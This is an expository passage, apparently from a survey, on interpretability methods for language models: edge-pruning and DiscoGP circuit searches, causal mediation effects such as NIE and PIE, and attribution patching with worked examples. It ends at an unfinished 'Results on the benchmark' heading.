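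Conmy and colleagues completed an IOI search in 8 minutes by using 50 prompts from a single template and giving each head one input instead of three, but larger runs sometimes took hours. Bhaskar and colleagues measured search times of 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400 on an H100, a powerful GPU. The 200-prompt search took just over half a second per edge. At that rate, searching CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters and about 3.87 million edges, would take 26 days. The actual time would be much longer because the model is about a hundred times as large, which makes each forward pass slower.

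### Edge Pruning: training a switch for each edge

Bhaskar and colleagues avoid testing edges one by one. Their method, Edge Pruning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives each edge from component j to component i a number zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, called a mask. Component i then receives

Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the output of component j on the clean prompt and ỹⱼ its output on the counterfactual prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces its value, as in ACDC. Values in between mix the two. A binary choice has no gradient, but this relaxed version does, so gradient descent can adjust all the masks together. The price is memory, because each component now reads its own mixture and the program has to store every component's output separately instead of keeping a single running sum.

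The masks shouldn't stay in between, since a circuit has to either contain an edge or not. Edge Pruning therefore draws each mask at random during training:

s = σ( ⅔ · log(u / (1 − u)) + a ), z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts a. The mask is exactly 0 if s is below 1/12 and exactly 1 if s is above 11/12, so a very negative a switches the edge off almost every time. The model's output during training already reflects complete removals, so rounding the masks at the end should change little.

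The loss has two parts:

loss = KL + λ₁(t − s̄) + λ₂(t − s̄)²

The KL term keeps the circuit's output close to the full model's. The other terms penalise any gap between s̄, the fraction of edges removed, and a target t, which rises from 0 over most of training. The method also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ during training to increase the penalty for missing the target. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once.

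They compared the methods on IOI sentences from many templates. They used circuits that keep 3.4% of the edges and tested them on sentences not used in the search.

| Method | Prompts used in the search | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 200 | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| ACDC | 400 | 0.88 | 11.3 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 200 | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
| Edge Pruning | 400 | 0.22 | 49 minutes |
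| Edge Pruning | 100,000 | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Both ACDC circuits do worse here than choosing randomly between the two names, which Bhaskar and colleagues say gives a KL divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning's time barely changes because the number of training steps is fixed. Gradient-based scoring, which estimates the effect of every edge at once, took only 21 seconds for 200 prompts, but its circuit had a KL divergence of 3.47. On a simpler version of the task with one template, ACDC and Edge Pruning were about equally good unless the circuits had to be very small, so Edge Pruning's advantage seems to depend on how varied the prompts are.

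The largest model in their experiments was CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions like "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts with an instruction, and for another using prompts with three solved examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
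| Circuit found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with solved examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Both circuits keep less than 0.04% of the edges and lose less than three points of accuracy on the prompts used to find them. The overlap suggests the model solves the task in partly the same way with either prompt. However, each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. A graph with a thousand edges is also still very hard to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues offer only a conjecture about one small region.

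Training all the masks together lets the search reverse earlier choices, which ACDC can't do. In the four-edge example, the circuit through A has a slightly lower loss than the circuit through B, and gradient descent could in principle find it from any starting point. But if the two heads were equally good, the choice between them would depend on the random numbers used in training. Bhaskar and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small when they repeated their search with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful, but any two usually shared only 50 to 70% of the edges that appeared in either.

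### DiscoGP: pruning weights as well as edges

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, apply masks to the model's individual weights as well as its edges. Their method, DiscoGP, differs from Edge Pruning in how it removes things, since it replaces the value on a deleted edge with zero. It uses strictly binary masks when it runs the model, but computes gradients as though they were continuous. The loss has three terms:

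loss = L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

L_faith is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the full model's answer. L_complete is low when the model without the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. L_sparse is roughly the average chance that a weight mask is open plus the average chance that an edge mask is open.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on grammatical agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves"), indirect object identification (IOI), and factual questions. All figures are percentages, and "the rest" means the model without the circuit.

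| Task | Method | Edges kept | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ACDC | 3.02 | 85.2 | 54.6 |
| Agreement | DiscoGP | 2.98 | 98.0 | 26.0 |
| IOI | ACDC | 2.45 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 2.03 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Facts | ACDC | 2.55 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Facts | DiscoGP | 2.09 | 98.5 | 0.3 |

DiscoGP also keeps only 1.8 to 3.3% of the weights. The comparison with ACDC is less clear because ACDC chose its edges while the deleted ones still carried counterfactual values, and this test sets them to zero. ACDC's IOI circuit may contain the parts that distinguish the names and still fail because it has lost general information about the sentence.

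Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation as the stricter test. They found that the vectors on the model's edges hardly change between a clean IOI sentence and its counterfactual. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. They conclude that a "deleted" edge can still pass on much of what the task requires. However, the small remaining difference may be what encodes the name.

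The last column is also weak evidence on IOI. Guessing between two names gives 50% accuracy, so the model fails without DiscoGP's circuit, but it fails equally without ACDC's. Setting even a few important edges to zero may disrupt the model, whether or not they belong to the mechanism for this task.

A search with enough masks could also construct a solution that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of trained models to destroy their abilities, then searching the shuffled models for circuits that reproduce the original models' output. On the induction task, an older method that learns masks for nodes made some progress on the shuffled model, especially when it set ablated activations to zero. DiscoGP also learns masks and ablates with zeros, and it has many more masks, so high accuracy is less convincing without the same check.

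*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that when DiscoGP was run on GPT-2 small with different random seeds, every resulting circuit reached at least 82% accuracy with at most 4.3% of the edges. The paper presents this as evidence that several small circuits can perform the same task.

### Searching without interventions

Masks require a lot of computation when researchers divide the model into smaller parts. Many now study features instead of heads. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that ideally represents one concept, and a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns thousands of them for each layer. Two layers with 16,000 features each have 256 million possible connections, and each connection would need its own mask.

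Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method called CircuitLasso that doesn't intervene on the model at all. It runs the model once on each prompt, records the activations, and then tries to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components by linear regression:

minimise ‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The matrix Zᵢ contains the earlier activations and Zⱼ the later ones. The second term sums the absolute values of the coefficients in A, which pushes weak ones to zero. Each remaining coefficient counts as an edge. The number of coefficients still grows with the square of the number of features, but fitting them requires no further runs of the model. The problem is also convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution as mask training can.

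In tests on 16 small models with known circuits and on IOI, Yin and colleagues report that CircuitLasso matched the accuracy of leading gradient-based methods in much less time. They didn't compare it with learned masks. They say it finds which components depend on which others, not how large the causal effects are. The regression could also connect two heads when neither affects the other. For example, the duplicate token and induction heads in the IOI circuit both respond to the first "John", so their outputs probably vary together across sentences. CircuitLasso may be most useful for narrowing down the candidates before researchers test them by intervention.

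### What these searches preserve

ACDC, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP all select edges by how removing them affects the output. If two skills support the same prediction, removing the edges of either one harms the output, so the search may keep both sets.

One of the passages in Conmy and colleagues' induction experiment could mention "Barack Obama" twice. In that passage, an edge used to recall the memorised word pair would count as much in the search as an edge used for induction.

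Counterfactual prompts can filter out some of this. If the changed prompt still ends in "Barack" but no longer contains the earlier mention, the direct path from the last token carries the same information in both runs, so deleting it has no effect. This filter works only for skills that the two prompts share exactly, and it does not work when the ablation uses zeros. DiscoGP's completeness term has the opposite effect. It penalises the search if the rest of the model can still give the right answer, so to avoid the penalty the circuit must include every skill that could produce "Obama", even those unrelated to induction.

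## Causal mediation and the effect that passes through a component

When researchers measure a component's contribution to a behaviour by the change in output after removing it, the result can depend on whether they use noising or denoising. Causal mediation analysis defines what each method measures. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed it to split the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. In a language model, the cause is a change to the prompt and the mediator is a component such as an attention head.

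### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without it. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headache needs to know the direct effect instead, which is how well the drug would work if it no longer made people take aspirin.

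A direct effect can be defined in two ways. The controlled direct effect of a drug is the difference it makes to outcomes when every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the difference it makes when each patient takes the dose of aspirin they would take without the drug. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero, because she would take no aspirin without the drug. But her controlled direct effect is not zero if the fixed dose is high enough.

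Indirect effects are harder to define because no dose of aspirin can block the drug's own action. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as she would have taken with it, so that any change must be due to the aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help the patient in his example, the drug's indirect effect on her is zero, like its natural direct effect. Both are zero even though the drug cures her, because the cure requires the drug and the aspirin together.

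Direct and indirect effects are difficult to measure in people. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the treatment isn't enough to separate them, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn, so researchers need further assumptions. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, credit Pearl with showing that the natural direct effect can be estimated from data if the causal model's error terms are independent. Researchers don't need these assumptions for a language model, because they can run it repeatedly on the same prompt, overwrite any activation, and measure the result.

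### The first use on language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these ideas to gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. They measure the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" after a prompt. In their example, "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the ratio rises to 13.1. They define the total effect as the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

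Changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt while keeping a neuron at its value for "nurse" measures the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron. Activation patching measures the indirect effect, which passes through the neuron, by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and giving the neuron its value for "man".

Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the profession word in 2,873 prompts made from 17 templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring", suggesting that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", suggesting that "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights from the pronoun. This tests the effect of where a head attends, but not of the information it copies from there.

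The bias comes from training, since GPT-2 small had an average total effect of 112 on the profession prompts, compared with 0.12 for the same architecture with random weights. The bias was also concentrated in a small part of the model. Patching only 10 of the 144 heads, mostly in the middle layers, had as much effect as patching all of them, and patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching every neuron. The effects of single neurons added up to only 4, so scoring neurons one at a time would have greatly understated their joint effect of 112.

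For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This surprised Vig and colleagues because nothing guarantees it in a nonlinear model. The effects do add up if patching a head changes the output by the same amount whichever of the two prompts the rest of the model receives. They tested this by fitting a line to the two sets of changes across every head and sentence. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept 0.00, but the fit explained only 78% of the variance, so the two changes agreed well on average but less well in individual cases.

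### The formulas, and a worked example

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the counterfactual prompt, and Y the output measure, such as the logit difference. M(a) is a component's output on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the result of running the model on the clean prompt with the component's counterfactual output inserted. Then

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

INT = NIE − PIE

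Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). The interaction effect (INT) is the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. The pure direct effect is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the change in output when everything except the component switches from the counterfactual prompt to the clean prompt.

Suppose the output is Y = 2M + B + 3MB, where M is the component and B stands for everything else. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Four runs give all the effects.

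| Run | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Clean, with the counterfactual M (noising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, with the clean M (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is 6. The NIE is 6 − 1 = 5, the PIE is 2 − 0 = 2, INT is 3, and the pure direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1. A researcher who uses noising would attribute five sixths of the total effect to M, and one who uses denoising would attribute a third. M alone adds 2, B alone adds 1, and the remaining 3 requires both. Both researchers are correct, but noising measures the NIE, which includes that 3 in M's effect, and denoising measures the PIE, which leaves it out.

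INT can also be negative. If Y = 2M + 2B − 2MB, either M or B alone produces the full output of 2. Noising M then has no effect because B still produces that output, so the NIE is 0. Denoising M restores the full output, so the PIE is 2 and INT is −2. Pearl's patient is the opposite case, because her recovery has the form Y = MB, which gives an NIE of 1 and a PIE of 0.

The names of these quantities vary between papers, and the same name can refer to different quantities. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use the definitions above and interpret the NIE as measuring how necessary a component is and the PIE as measuring whether it is sufficient. They note that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls the NIE the total indirect effect.

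| Formula | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | NIE | Total indirect effect (VanderWeele) |
| Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | PIE | Natural indirect effect (Pearl; Vig and colleagues) |
| Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect (Pearl; Vig and colleagues) |

The entries for Vig and colleagues treat their edited prompt, the one with "man", as a. If "The nurse said that" is a instead, their indirect effect becomes the NIE with its sign reversed. More generally, swapping the two prompts turns the NIE into −PIE and the PIE into −NIE. INT stays the same, because the formula

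INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

treats both prompts alike. The word "pure" therefore doesn't mean that the PIE is closer to a component's true effect. It means that the rest of the model is in the state that the researcher chose as the baseline.

### Why every component has a bypass

If changing the prompt could affect the output only through the mediator M, then noising and denoising M would both measure the total effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that this can't be assumed for any single component of a transformer, because the residual stream always provides a path around that component.

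After the attention heads of a layer have added their outputs, the stream is

z = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

where x is the stream before the layer and h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of its heads. If M is the first head, everything else in the sum is its bypass. With h for the head's output and r for the bypass, later layers receive only the sum r + h. An MLP has a bypass too, since the stream that it reads also continues past it.

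Patching the head changes h but not r. If Ψ is the function that the rest of the model applies to the stream, and r′ and h′ are the counterfactual values, then

NIE = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′)

PIE = Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′)

Both formulas replace h′ with h, but noising does this with the clean bypass in place and denoising with the counterfactual bypass. The two results are equal if Ψ is affine, meaning that Ψ(z) = c + w·z for a constant c and fixed weights w. The bypass then cancels out, both formulas reduce to w·(h − h′), and INT is zero.

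The later layers of a transformer aren't affine, because softmax, layer normalisation and the nonlinear step in each MLP make the effect of one term depend on the others. For example, if Ψ(z) = z² and r and h both go from 0 to 1, the NIE is 2² − 1² = 3 and the PIE is 1² − 0² = 1. INT is therefore 2, even though the model only adds the head's output to the bypass.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a general formula for models whose later layers are smooth:

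INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ over the region between the four runs. These derivatives measure curvature, or how much the effect of moving the stream in one direction changes when it also moves in another. In the example with z², both changes are 1 and the second derivative is 2, so the result is again 2.

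According to this formula, INT is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers are nearly affine in that region. To test the first condition, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six heads from the IOI circuit and gradually moved each head's patched output from its clean value to its counterfactual value. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The formula could also explain the agreement that Vig and colleagues found, since changing "she" to "he" is a small edit.

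### How often the two measures disagree

To find out how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the NIE and the PIE for every attention head and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
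| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a year) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The counterfactual prompts for subject-verb agreement change one word from singular to plural or the reverse, so the high correlation fits the formula. But these tasks differ in many ways besides the similarity of their prompts. Comparing the two IOI rows for GPT-2 small is more informative because the task and model are the same. Replacing the names with unrelated ones, instead of swapping them, lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509.

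Rank correlations can exaggerate the problem because they give heads with almost no effect as much weight as important ones. Many heads have almost no effect, so small differences among them can lower the correlation considerably. This may be why the correlation for gender bias looks low compared with the results of Vig and colleagues. On IOI, however, the important heads also change rank. Head 8.6 ranks first of 144 by NIE and 133rd by PIE.

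Interaction effects are almost absent from some of the models used to test circuit discovery. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass therefore rarely affect the same operation. In most of these models, a method that confuses the NIE with the PIE gets almost the same result, so success on them is weak evidence that the method will work on a language model trained on text.

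### Previous-token heads on the IOI task

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then looked at the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, using 1,000 prompt pairs. Each counterfactual prompt has the same template as the clean one but contains three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for some of the heads, with their ranks among all 144 in brackets.

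| Head | Role | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.45 (7) | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 |
| 2.2 | Previous token | 0.06 (26) | −0.01 (123) | 0.07 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.44 (8) | 0.00 (52) | 0.44 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
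| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 |

Both previous-token heads have a PIE close to zero. Head 4.11 clearly matters when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, but restoring its output in a run on the counterfactual prompt has almost no effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the counterfactual prompt has no repeated name for these heads to help detect.

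The two-layer induction mechanism shows why. On the text "START A B C A", with the invented numbers used earlier, the induction head raises the logit of B by 4.95 if the tag from the previous-token head matches the current token, and by 1.0 if it doesn't. The effects of the previous-token head on this logit depend on which tokens the counterfactual text changes.

| Counterfactual text | NIE | PIE | INT |
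|---|---|---|---|
| START **D** B C A | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0 |
| START A B C **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| START **D** B C **E** | 3.95 | 0 | 3.95 |
| START **D** B C **D** | 3.95 | −3.95 | 7.90 |

In the first row, the current token is still A, so restoring the tag restores the match. In the second row, the tag is the same in both texts, so patching it changes nothing. In the third row, noising breaks the match, but denoising puts the tag for A into a text whose last token is E, so there is still no match. The IOI prompts with unrelated names are like this row. In the last row, the counterfactual text has its own repetition, and inserting the tag for A breaks that match. The total effect is zero, although the head matters in both texts.

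A researcher using denoising to look for the previous-token skill could therefore miss it completely if her counterfactual prompts change both occurrences of the repeated token. If they change only the second occurrence, she could miss it with noising as well.

### What each ranking leaves out

In the published values, the 26 heads ranked highest by NIE include 19 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and the 26 ranked highest by PIE include 14. The PIE selection leaves out eight of the nine previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads. The NIE selection includes all nine, but NIE ranks the name movers and several of their backups too low. The four backup heads that behave much like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

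Part of this comes from ranking heads by signed values, which puts those with large negative effects at the bottom. Ranking by the absolute value of the NIE would bring back four of the seven missing heads but push the previous-token head 2.2 out of the top 26.

The negative NIE of head 9.6 is surprising for a name mover, but Wang and colleagues had patched only its direct route to the output. Patching the whole head also changes the input of every later head, and some of these probably compensate for the loss or stop suppressing the right answer. The NIE measures the change in the output with all these later changes included, which can be very different from what the component itself writes.

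Vaidyanathan and colleagues group the heads by PIE and INT. Name movers and most of the backup heads that resemble them have a negative INT, so each adds less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. Previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads have a positive INT and a PIE near zero, so they contribute only in the right context. Negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. INT is positive in both of the last two groups for different reasons, so its sign alone doesn't identify a head's role. A single number per head also can't show which other components the head interacts with.

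### Limits of the evidence

Vaidyanathan and colleagues relied on already knowing the heads' roles to interpret these values. They acknowledge that other behaviours may not divide so neatly between groups of heads, in which case INT would be a hard-to-interpret mixture. Their detailed account of what INT means for individual heads comes from this one task in GPT-2 small.

The PIE also varies widely between prompts for most heads. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 for head 8.6, whose average is −0.02, so restoring this head helps on some prompts and hurts on others. For the previous-token head 4.11, the standard deviation is only about 0.05, small compared with its NIE of 0.45, so its PIE is close to zero on most prompts, not just on average.

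The NIE and the PIE can agree and still both miss a head's role, so their agreement doesn't show that the prompts are well chosen. With swapped names, the two rankings on IOI nearly match, but the NIE leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Swapping the names probably has this effect because it leaves the repeated name in the same position in the sentence, so the position signal in these heads' outputs hardly changes.

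The definitions also require a counterfactual prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation inserts a value the component doesn't produce on any input, so there is no second prompt in which to restore the component, and neither the PIE nor INT is defined. The same applies to zero ablation, which Chen and colleagues use in their search for skill paths. Such a search can measure how much removing a component changes the output, but it can't divide this change into a PIE and an interaction.

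### A quantity that a score can get wrong

Measuring both effects exactly for a prompt pair takes two patched runs per component, plus one ordinary run on each prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so measuring them all takes 290 runs per pair, which is manageable. Measuring its 32,923 edges would take almost 66,000, so researchers who work with edges or larger models often use faster estimates.

Researchers can use these definitions to check such estimates. If a fast method gives head 4.11 a score of 0.40 on the IOI prompts with unrelated names, the score is a good estimate of the NIE of 0.45 but a bad estimate of the PIE of zero. Whether the score is right depends on which effect the method is supposed to estimate. A researcher therefore has to state the component, the output measure, both prompts, and which prompt the rest of the model reads while the component changes.

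## Attribution scores as gradient estimates

Attribution patching estimates the NIE of every edge in a model from two ordinary runs and a set of gradients, without a separate patched run for each edge. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation measures how fast the output changes when any one number in that activation increases slightly. A backward pass computes these gradients for the whole model, working from the output back to the embeddings. A forward and a backward pass together take only a few times as much compute as a forward pass alone.

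### The first-order formula

Noising changes a component's output from M(a) to M(a′). If the model's output depended on M in a straight line, its slope would be enough to predict the result:

Y(a, M(a′)) ≈ Y(a) + (M(a′) − M(a)) · ∂Y/∂M

Here ∂Y/∂M is the gradient on the clean prompt. Rearranging gives the attribution score:

NIE ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M

Suppose a head outputs (1.0, 0.5) on the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.9) on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient is (2, −1). The score is 0.8 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 2.0, so noising the head should lower the logit difference by about 2.0. This estimate doesn't require patching the head.

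Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the formula to edges and call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). A component's input xᵢ is a sum with one term per incoming edge. A small increase in any term increases the sum by the same amount, so all edges into a component share one gradient, the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The score of the edge from j to i is therefore

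(yⱼ − ỹⱼ) · ∂Y/∂xᵢ

where yⱼ and ỹⱼ are the outputs of component j on the clean and counterfactual prompts. One backward pass provides ∂Y/∂xᵢ for every component, and the rest is multiplication. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the highest averages.

EAP doesn't work with every output measure. The KL divergence from the full model is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched clean run, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score 0. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures such as the logit difference. When a behaviour has no obvious right and wrong answer, researchers have to construct a measure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) constructs one for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier, and checks that the measure tracks the behaviour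 before using it to search for a circuit.

### Comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and, in a small model, completing the documentation of Python functions. They counted an edge as correct if earlier researchers had included it in their circuit for the task. For each circuit size, they plotted the share of correct edges a method found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

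EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks and on average, while ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-made circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25, though that circuit is itself an imperfect standard.

Surprisingly, EAP does better than a search that uses exact patching, even though EAP only approximates it. Syed and colleagues checked the accuracy of EAP's scores by comparing them with exact patching on the Python task. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, so accuracy can't be the reason. A ranking can recover the known edges without accurate scores, as long as those edges end up near the top.

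They also fitted a line with a slope of 0.531 and concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope doesn't really support this, since it is low mainly because the two sets of scores agree so poorly. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the two standard deviations must be almost equal. Overestimation is clear only for a few outlying edges, including some that start at the embeddings.

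### Averaging the gradient

A simple example shows how the estimate goes wrong. Let Y = M², where M is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Noising M lowers Y by 1. But the gradient is 2M, which is 2 at the clean value, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 2. Between the two values the gradient falls steadily from 2 to 0, and its average, 1, gives the correct drop.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this idea in EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older attribution method. EAP-IG computes the gradients at m points between the two prompts and averages them. At point i, the model reads the mixture

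(i/m) · clean embeddings + (1 − i/m) · counterfactual embeddings

With one step, this is ordinary EAP and gives 2 in the example. Two steps give 1.5, five give 1.2 and thirty give 1.03.

Hanna and colleagues tried EAP-IG with 2 to 50 steps on IOI, greater-than and gender bias. Two steps produced an unfaithful circuit for greater-than, but the circuits from three or more steps were about equally faithful. They settled on five, which makes EAP-IG take five times as long as EAP. They also found that EAP-IG's scores did not closely match the exact effects of patching, even though its circuits were faithful.

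Averaging the gradient makes a large difference for the previous-token skill. On the text "START A B C A", with the invented numbers used earlier, the induction head adds 5p to the logit of B, where p = eˢ/(eˢ + 4) is its attention to B and s is 6 if the tag matches. The gradient with respect to s is 5p(1 − p). At s = 6, the head gives B 99% of its attention, so a small change in s has almost no effect and the gradient is only 0.049. Removing the tag lowers s by 6, so attribution patching predicts a loss of 6 × 0.049 = 0.29, but the true loss is 3.95. If only the first A differs between the two prompts, averaging over five steps predicts a loss of 3.44, and averaging over ten predicts 3.71.

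This flattening occurs wherever a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method, GIM, that computes the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly. GIM's designers consider the flattening a major reason why gradients fail in language models.

### Which effect a score estimates

Taking more steps reduces the approximation error, but a researcher still has to decide which effect to approximate. In the earlier example Y = 2M + B + 3MB, where M and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, the gradient with respect to M is 2 + 3B. This doesn't depend on M, so the output is linear in M and attribution patching makes no approximation error. The score is 5 with the gradient from the clean prompt, which is exactly the NIE, and 2 with the gradient from the counterfactual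 prompt, which is exactly the PIE, so a better approximation can't remove the difference.

EAP-IG gives 3.5, halfway between the PIE and the NIE, because it mixes the embeddings of the whole prompt and so changes B together with M. At a fraction t of the way from the counterfactual to the clean prompt, the gradient is 2 + 3t, which averages 3.5. To estimate the NIE, a researcher would have to hold B at its clean value and vary only M, which takes separate runs for each component and loses the speed advantage.

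In the table, each score is a gradient multiplied by the change in the component's output, and the last column assumes many steps.

| Case | NIE | Score from the clean prompt | PIE | Score from the counterfactual prompt | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = M² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = 2M + B + 3MB | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Previous-token head, first A changed | 3.95 | 0.29 | 3.95 | 4.80 | 3.95 |
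| Previous-token head, both A's changed to different tokens | 3.95 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |

In the last row, the averaged score is no closer to the NIE than to the PIE. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG matched exact patching poorly.

Subtracting the counterfactual score from the clean score doesn't reliably estimate INT, because the difference can come from a curve in the component's own effect as well as from a dependence on other components. The subtraction gives the correct value for the second row, where 5 − 2 = 3. For Y = M² it gives 2, although INT is zero because M has nothing to interact with.

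Some methods change the backward pass instead of averaging. For example, when the model multiplies two activations, AttnLRP passes half of the gradient to each factor. In the second row, M would get 2 for its own term and 1.5 for its half of the product, for a total of 3.5 again. This score divides credit between M and B reasonably, but no single patching experiment measures it.

### Results on the benchmark

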